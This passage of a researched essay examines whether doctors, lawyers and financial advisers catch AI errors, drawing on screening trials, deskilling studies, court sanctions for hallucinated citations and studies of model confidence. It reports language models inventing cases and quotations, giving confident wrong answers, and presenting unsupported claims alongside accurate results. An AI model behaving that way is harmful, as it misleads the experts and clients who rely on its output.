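The researchers also included far more errors than doctors would normally meet. Errors appeared in 22% of the draft replies, 30% of the test mammograms and half of the written cases given to the doctors who received flawed advice. These high rates exaggerate how many errors reach patients, but they may also make doctors look more vigilant than they are, since people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to keep looking. Biro and colleagues point out that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable.

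For example, when 4 drafts in 18 are faulty and doctors miss two-thirds of the errors, about 15% of the replies go out with an error. Suppose a better system makes an error in one draft in 100, and the doctors, who now rarely see an error, miss nine out of ten. Then fewer than 1% of replies go out with an error. The patients are much safer, almost entirely because of the software, and the doctors' review protects them less than before.

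### Trials in which doctors did better with AI

Experiments with planted errors measure only the harm that AI does when it is wrong. Patients also need to know whether doctors who use AI do better overall, and in breast screening they do.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. According to Sánchez, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do.

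Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Statistically, these figures are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so they show that AI screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

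This trial is the most useful evidence in the field for the woman in the mammogram example. If her hospital works as the Swedish ones did, her letter is about as dependable as one from two radiologists without AI, and perhaps more so. But the trial tested only one system in one country, and it did not follow the women long enough to show whether screening with AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

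It also doesn't show that the radiologists caught the AI's errors, because it measured how well they and the system did together. They could have missed as many of the system's errors as the readers in the eye-tracking study did, and still have done better overall because the system found so many cancers they would have overlooked. So the patient has good reason to believe her letter, but that reason is how well radiologists and the system performed together when tested, not her radiologist's ability to catch the system's mistakes.

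AI has also helped doctors find growths in the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients when they used software that marks possible growths on the screen, and in 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been weaker, and Zhou's own hospital stopped using such software after a three-month trial showed no benefit.

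A doctor can check a mark on a screen by looking at the spot, but a written diagnosis is harder to check. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, half with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must often have failed to benefit from good advice, though the trial did not measure why. They may have asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impressions. A doctor who rejects the AI's answers keeps its errors from reaching patients, but also its correct diagnoses. Review helps only if doctors are right often enough when they overrule the AI, and these doctors would probably have done better to overrule it less.

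Larger trials with real patients began to appear in 2026. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes one that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The trial's 103 clinical officers diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a language model in their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result favoured the model, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reviewers found no sign that the model had harmed anyone. Any errors the model made did not cause a detectable rise in treatment failures, either because there were few of them or because the officers caught them.

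In another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared assessments for specialists. The researchers then tried to tell from the specialists' notes who had received one, and did hardly better than chance. They consider this strong evidence that the specialists were not simply copying the AI. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually wrote what the specialists would have written anyway. The result also doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong assessment.

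### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill to check it

If experience helps doctors catch errors, it matters whether they keep their skills once AI does part of the work. The most widely discussed evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done there without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

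The study was not a randomized comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, but this would have hidden a decline rather than caused one. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and the number of cancers did not differ significantly. If they lost some skill, it was mostly in finding the less dangerous growths.

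van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, they argue, people practise that part less and attend to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. This becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work "hypothesis-generating". They add an awkward possibility for the randomized trials. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, some trials may have compared AI with doctors whom it had already weakened, and so exaggerated its benefit.

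A later and larger study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
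|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent gain among the inexperienced, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase. So the AI did not noticeably damage the beginners' skills or lastingly improve them.

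The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term abilities, but less so for patients, since most hospitals that adopt AI intend to keep it. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. But doctors might have improved over those three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

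None of these studies measured the skill that matters most here, which is noticing what the AI has missed while using it. Troya and colleagues provide indirect evidence: people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when software was marking the growths. Someone who looks at less of the image has less chance of seeing a growth that the software has not marked. In another letter about the Polish study, two doctors in Israel, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, worry that trainees who learn with AI may never develop the search habits of the best endoscopists. If so, hospitals would eventually run short of experienced readers like those who resisted bad advice in the aneurysm study.

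Proposed remedies include regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each AI output is and teaching them how the system reasons. He added that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their decisions.

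## Whether accountability makes experts check: evidence from law

Dratsch remarked that people rely less blindly on automation when they feel accountable, and lawyers are a better test of this than radiologists. A lawyer who files a brief in a US federal court must sign it, and under Rule 11 her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. If she hasn't, the judge can fine her, throw out the brief or report her to the authority that licenses her. The opposing lawyer also has a strong reason to look for her mistakes.

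Much of what a lawyer has to check is easy to check. A brief supports its claims about the law by citing earlier court decisions, and she can look up a decision in a few minutes without knowing anything about how an AI system works. If answering for a claim were enough to make experts check it, as someone drawn to Koskinen's argument or the assurance theory might hope, lawyers would hardly ever cite cases that do not exist.

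### Counting invented cases

Language models sometimes make up cases, quotations or facts, which lawyers call hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about them in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Most of the people in these decisions are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the date of the analysis.

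These counts don't show how often lawyers who use AI file fake citations. The database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It does not track fake citations that no court wrote about. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier US count of about 955 documented hallucinations with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, or one per 41,000 cases. Clio admits that the true figure is almost certainly higher, because some fakes escape notice. The 40 million must also include many cases that ended without anyone using AI or writing a brief. A useful rate would require the number of briefs written with AI and the number of fakes in them, and nobody knows either.

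Hundreds of lawyers have signed material that they could have discredited with a quick search, so signing a document does not guarantee checking it. Charlotin himself doubts that hallucinations are a major problem, and he may be right.

### Who gets caught, and with which tools

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at the 114 US decisions involving lawyers that were in the database in October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and public offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

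If accountability were enough to make lawyers careful, those who practise alone should be among the most careful, because they have nobody to share the blame with. The figures do not prove that they are less careful than other lawyers, because most American firms are small and Pfefferkorn could not count how many briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also catch more fakes before filing. If they do, that would suggest that checking depends on time and staff as well as on fear of punishment. Fines do not reduce the heavy caseloads, lack of support and family obligations that Pfefferkorn mentions.

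Some lawyers also had reason to think their tools were safe. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named a tool. Of those, 18 named ChatGPT, but six named AI products from Westlaw, one of the two main legal research services. Such products usually search a collection of real cases, then have a language model write an answer from what they find. This reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a real source that did not support it. At a rate of 17%, a lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

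Magesh and colleagues tested the tools of 2024, and today's are probably better but still imperfect. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". According to Charlotin's database, another judge was more forgiving in January, when a lawyer had cited a nonexistent criminal case because of Bloomberg Law, another research service. The judge imposed no sanction because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

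A lawyer may cite AI output without setting out to use AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

### One error and several responsible people

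A claim in a legal case usually passes through several people, each of whom has a duty to get it right. *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows how little this can help. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle part of the case, and he wrote the 2025 sanctions order.

A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline for a ten-page brief. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, a much larger firm working for the same client, without telling them that it came from AI. They did not ask, and they put the outline's research into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, at least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were fake.

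Wilner found the cited cases persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read them. When he could not find two of them, he emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates thanked him for catching the errors and sent a new version without those two cases, but it still contained about half a dozen other errors. He learned that the errors came from AI only when he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. He said the use of AI "affirmatively misled me", and he had almost put the invented material into an order of his own.

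The lawyers at K&L Gates thought they were relying on a colleague, not on AI. Before language models, an outline full of citations was good evidence that its author had at least looked at the cases, because it would have been hard to write otherwise. It is weaker evidence now that AI can produce an outline that looks the same. Accountability may even have made the firm less likely to check, since a lawyer has less reason to check research when she believes that another lawyer, with his own licence at stake, has already done so. When Wilner emailed about some of the citations, the firm had a strong reason to doubt the whole brief, but it removed only the ones he had asked about.

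Wilner struck out the briefs, refused the client's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not punish any individual lawyer, because he found their apologies sincere. The client, Mrs Lacey, paid none of the money but lost her chance of getting the documents, although he acknowledged that she was not at fault.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a judge issued an order that cited two invented cases. The husband had obtained the divorce by publishing a notice of the suit instead of delivering the papers to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her, and the order denied her request. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases earlier and appears to have drafted the order, which US judges often ask the winning side to do.

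According to Watkins (2025), the wife in *Shahid v. Esaam* pointed out on appeal that the trial court's order relied on fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer ignored this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were either fictitious or irrelevant. One of the fictitious ones supported a request that the wife pay the lawyer's fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. It suspected that AI had been used but did not determine how the fake citations got in. Until then, the wife had an order saying that her divorce would stand. It rested on nonexistent cases, even though a layperson could hardly find a better source on what a court has decided about her than an order signed by a judge.

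Judges have also issued rulings containing such errors. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out incorrect quotations and facts. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, that a law clerk in Wingate's had used the AI search tool Perplexity, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

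In all four cases, the mistakes were found by someone other than the people who had vouched for the material. In Lacey it was the reader, and in the others it was lawyers on the side that stood to lose. This is a strength of courts that medicine lacks, because nobody has the job of attacking the radiologist's letter before the patient relies on it. But it depends on having an opponent who checks. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which the lawyers on both sides had relied on AI. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check.

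Lawyers from other states usually need a local lawyer to join them when they appear in a federal court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him seems fair, since he owned up to a failure that was mostly other people's. But his signature made the brief no more likely to be right, because he had no time to read it.

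### Expert witnesses who used AI

Judges and jurors are laypeople when an expert witness testifies about engineering or finance, and courts have developed ways to test such testimony. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, but it cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not noticed that it made up the references.

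In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She found his explanation plausible but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was especially troubled that he normally used reference software to check citations in his academic papers but had not done so for the court. He was apparently less careful under penalty of perjury than in his ordinary work. One case proves little, but it suggests that routines may protect readers better than penalties do. The judge also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

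Hancock stood by the substance of his declaration, and it may well have been sound. The judge could not assess the substance herself, so she treated the errors she could see as evidence of how careful he had been with the rest. This is a sensible way for a layperson to reason, but it works only when some of the errors are visible. An expert who deletes the fake references but leaves in a subtly wrong summary of real research would pass the same test.

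In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a family trust in New York, a damages expert testified in 2024 about how much the trust had lost because its trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. He had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check his calculations, but he could not remember what he had asked it, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked.

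The court then tested Copilot by asking for the value of $250,000 invested in a certain Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021. On three of the court's computers, Copilot produced $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge thought that any variation called the tool's reliability into question. When the court asked whether such calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot answered that experts should verify them first.

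The variation among Copilot's three answers matters less than the judge thought. They differ by only about 0.3%, which would rarely change the outcome of a dispute, and three identical answers could all have been wrong. The fund's returns are public, so anyone with a spreadsheet could have worked out the correct figure. The more serious problem was that the expert offered Copilot's output as confirmation of his own work but could not say what he had asked, so the judge could not tell whether it confirmed anything. The judge would have faced the same difficulty with a human assistant whose instructions the expert had forgotten, though the assistant could have testified. The court also found the expert's testimony unreliable for other reasons. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that a judge can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

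### Rules for evidence from AI

In US federal courts, Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI. The party that calls the expert must show that her testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that she has applied reliably. The rule is less clear when nobody with expertise testifies. For example, a police officer who doesn't know how face-recognition software works might run a photograph through it and tell the jury that it matched the defendant. The defendant's lawyer could question the officer, but the officer couldn't explain how the software found the match.

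A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version, printed in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments". The drafters were thus trying to separate AI from ordinary instruments, a distinction that people who defend AI as just another instrument consider unnecessary.

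Public comments on proposed Rule 707 were mixed. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that unexplained AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem yet. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This could happen, for example, if a party could satisfy the rule with paperwork instead of bringing an expert whom the other side can question.

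The commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert. Some wanted to always require one, while others thought unbiased validation tests could show a system is reliable. The committee's new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires advance notice to the other side.

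The rule remains a proposal. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend it for now, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above it agreed in June. The committee then scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

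DeVito and Jurs, in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, would go much further. They sort systems by how far people can examine them:

- Courts should admit evidence from transparent systems, such as the machines that identify drugs by separating and weighing their molecules, without any new conditions.
- Some systems are secret but could in principle be explained, such as commercial software that works out whose DNA is in a mixed sample. Courts should admit their results only if the developer discloses the code and data, and an accused person should get an expert to examine them.
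- Courts should exclude evidence from inherently opaque systems, including many neural networks, because no judge can assess their reliability.

DeVito and Jurs imagine a witness who cannot describe how he reached his opinion or which factors mattered, and says only that nobody has ever found him wrong. Any judge would exclude him, and they think a neural network is in the same position. They also note that US courts for decades admitted comparisons of hair, bite marks and shoe prints that later turned out to lack scientific support, and they fear that AI evidence will lead courts to convict innocent people in the same way.

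The history of forensic science supports a different conclusion. Hair and bite-mark examiners could explain their reasoning at length, and juries believed them partly for that reason, but no one had good measurements of how often they were wrong. When a council of scientific advisers to the US president reviewed these methods in 2016, it asked for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose true source is known and count the mistakes without asking how the examiners think. If such studies can validate a human examiner, it is hard to see why they could never validate a neural network. Independent testers can measure a system's record on thousands of samples, whereas the imaginary witness can offer only his own word about his. A blanket exclusion would also prevent defendants from using an accurate system to clear themselves.

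US courts have mostly accepted testing of software in place of disclosure of its code. DeVito and Jurs cite decisions by a federal appeals court in 2021 and New York's highest court in 2022 that admitted results from DNA software based on validation studies. They found only one decision that ordered a developer to reveal its code. They argue for excluding opaque systems, and they also object that courts rely on the programmers' own internal studies. The objection is the stronger argument, because a developer has an interest in the result and may have tested cleaner samples than the police usually collect. A judge could require independent tests on samples like the one in the case, similar to the Michigan researchers' test of Epic's sepsis model. Even then, a defendant whom the software wrongly matched could only tell the jury that its error rate is not zero.

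### What sanctions have changed

In June 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case was reported around the world, but similar incidents multiplied despite the publicity and the punishment. The use of AI was also growing quickly, so the proportion of lawyers using it who failed to check its output may still have fallen.

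Self-represented people are a rough comparison for lawyers, because they can lose their cases or have to pay costs but have no licence at risk. If lawyers were being more careful because they feared losing their licences, one might expect their share of the decisions to shrink.

| US decisions in Charlotin's database | Lawyers | Self-represented people | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 114 | 160 | 42% |
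| October 2026 (Vaquill AI) | 587 | 885 | 40% |

The share barely changed during a year in which the number of decisions more than quintupled. This is weak evidence, because the two counts define the groups slightly differently and lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public. But it does not suggest that professional discipline had a large effect.

The penalties may be too light and too rare to make checking worthwhile. In Vaquill AI's count of 587 US decisions involving lawyers, courts imposed a professional sanction in 116. Payments appear in 158, with a median of $3,000. If a lawyer values her time at $300 an hour and needs five minutes to check each of 27 citations, the number in the Lacey brief, checking costs her $675. If her AI tool invents something in one brief in ten and courts notice half the time, she has a 5% chance of being caught without checking. Checking then saves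 her money only if being caught would cost her more than $13,500. A suspension or a ruined reputation would easily cost that much, but a typical fine would not. With a better tool that invents something in only one brief in 100, the threshold rises to $135,000. So as AI improves, the same penalties give lawyers less reason to check, much as doctors may relax when a system rarely errs.

Penalties also vary. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that responded to false citations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence". One judge dissented and wanted sanctions. A court in Oregon imposed more than $110,000 in penalties in a single case. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

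Several of these courts wrote that they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest once someone noticed the fakes. This encourages candour, which helps the court and the other side limit the damage. But a lawyer who reads these decisions may learn to confess promptly rather than to check beforehand.

The number of recorded decisions about hallucinations has fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and courts often rule months after a lawyer files a brief. If the decline is real, Robert thinks the main cause is better AI, not more careful lawyers. Clients benefit whatever the cause, but if he is right, the benefit comes from better software rather than from holding lawyers responsible for what they sign.

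The errors that remain may be harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements about real cases. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by looking it up, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports her argument, which takes far longer than five minutes.

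*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and misdescribed the law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the brief and had not checked the result. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a policy on AI and had trained over 200 people. The court did not penalize the firm, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself.

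Courts have even less control over a brief whose citations are all accurate but whose arguments no lawyer has thought about. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes filings that a licensed lawyer signed but that reflected no lawyer's own analysis of the case. A judge can check whether a cited case exists, but proving that the signer contributed nothing is much harder. It would be harder still for the client, who hired the lawyer because she could not judge the arguments herself.

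## Whether doubt reaches the client: evidence from finance and studies of confidence

An expert who relies on AI can fail his client by passing on a false claim, or by passing on a claim without the uncertainty that should go with it. The second failure is harder to detect. Anyone who looks up an invented case can see that it does not exist, but a claim stated too confidently may still be true.

Suppose a client asks her financial adviser whether a company will repay its bond. If it does, she will earn £1,000 on her £10,000. If it goes bankrupt, she will lose £9,000. On average, the investment breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90%. The adviser's AI system predicts repayment, and its predictions in such cases have been right 80% of the time. He tells her "They'll repay", and she invests. Clients in her position lose an average of £1,000. If he had said "probably, about 80%", she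 would not have invested.

Four times out of five, the company does repay. The client has then made a bad bet that happened to pay off, so she has no complaint and may trust her adviser more next time. Lost doubt is therefore hard to detect from results. It is also sometimes harmless, because a client who needed only a 70% chance of repayment would have been right to invest however the adviser put it. The doubt matters when the chance a client needs lies between the chance the evidence supports and the chance she thinks she has.

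### How confident AI systems claim to be

A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. If the adviser's system is badly calibrated, he may mislead his client even if he repeats its stated confidence exactly.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. They scored the results by taking the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squaring it and averaging. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 did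 worse than the guesser. One of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did worst of all, with 0.367.

This score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, since the guesser is perfectly calibrated and still gets 0.1875. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared average confidence with accuracy, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable in this technology. The questions in the study were odd, though, such as what the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book was, or what colour a kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

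A test closer to an adviser's work appeared in September. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents. (This is Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx, not the author of the medical review.) To say whether a fund may buy more of something it already holds, for example, a model had to find the fund's current rules, the limit they set on any one holding, and the fund's latest value, in three documents that did not mention each other. Sometimes the models had only the relevant documents, and sometimes these were buried among many others. For two of the models, the answers given with at least 90% confidence turned out as follows:

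| Model and documents | Average stated confidence | Share marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, buried | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 98.4% | 81.4% |

If these rates held for bonds, an adviser using Fable 5 with the right documents could simply pass on the model's confidence. But if he used GPT-5.6-sol, he could honestly report a figure of 98% and his client would still make the bad bet.

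The gaps in the table are probably too large, because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers for trivial reasons, such as writing "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried condition were given with at least 80% confidence, but this falls to about 50% when the marking is provisionally corrected. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study had only 41 questions and a single author, but confident wrong answers were common however Sánchez scored them.

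*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether a text was faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts were more consistent with the confidence they stated, which is a sign of improvement, but a model can be consistent in this way and still be too confident.

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure applies to an answer as a whole rather than to each claim in it. While preparing his paper, Sánchez asked Fable 5 about his own experiment. In the same tone, it gave him accurate tables of results and three unsupported claims about how he had designed the study. An expert who checked only the tables would have had good reason to trust those claims too.

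### What readers infer from an answer

Most AI answers come without a probability, so readers have to judge from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

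Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it was missing from their explanations.

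In a second experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers also responded to wording. They gave an answer a lower chance of being right when it began "I am not sure" and a higher one when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate.

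Their readers did not then answer the questions any better, because they rarely knew more than the model. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept it. Knowing that an answer is doubtful can still help someone who has no better answer. For example, the client with £10,000 does not need to predict bankruptcies herself if she can decline to invest.

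These were older models, and the readers were laypeople. An expert reading about her own subject has other ways to judge an answer, though many clinicians who use OpenEvidence ask about specialties other than their own.

Many systems also display what looks like reasoning, such as phrases about weighing evidence and reconsidering assumptions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this encourages people to treat a system as a careful thinker who knows more than they do. As with other AI explanations, the displayed steps may not be the ones the system followed, and users often see only a summary of them. The paper reports no experiment, but it cites one by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Laypeople who saw explanations became more prone to automation bias, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. If that is typical, displayed reasoning is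 riskier for patients who ask a chatbot than for experienced doctors.

The same paper describes a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to add twenty minutes, because she can see when the machine stops. People who use AI summaries often miss such lessons because they don't check. Fewer than 1% of those who see Google's AI summary above their search results click through to check a source. An investor who is willing to check may still have to wait ten years for the answer.

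### How an AI's confidence rubs off on its user

An expert who works with a confident system may become more confident too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 US adults guess from details such as age and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases on their own, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 on their own again. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and its average confidence was about 80%, so it was well calibrated.

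In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. Their confidence moved towards the AI's average all the same, and it stayed closer to that average after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change. On their own they were right about 64% of the time throughout. Someone whose confidence rose from 70% to 78% had therefore become more overconfident, by picking up a level of confidence that the AI had earned and she had not. (Participants who began above 80% tended to come down, which did them good.)

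The effect was moderate, and it was weaker when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. That is a concern for professions where feedback comes late or never. A radiologist may wait two years to find out that she missed a cancer, and an adviser may never learn what would have happened to the bond he advised against. Experts doing familiar work may be less affected than online volunteers guessing incomes. But if Li and colleagues' result holds for experts, an adviser who says "I'm fairly sure myself, and the software agrees" has given his client less independent support than either of them thinks.

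### Summaries that leave out the qualifications

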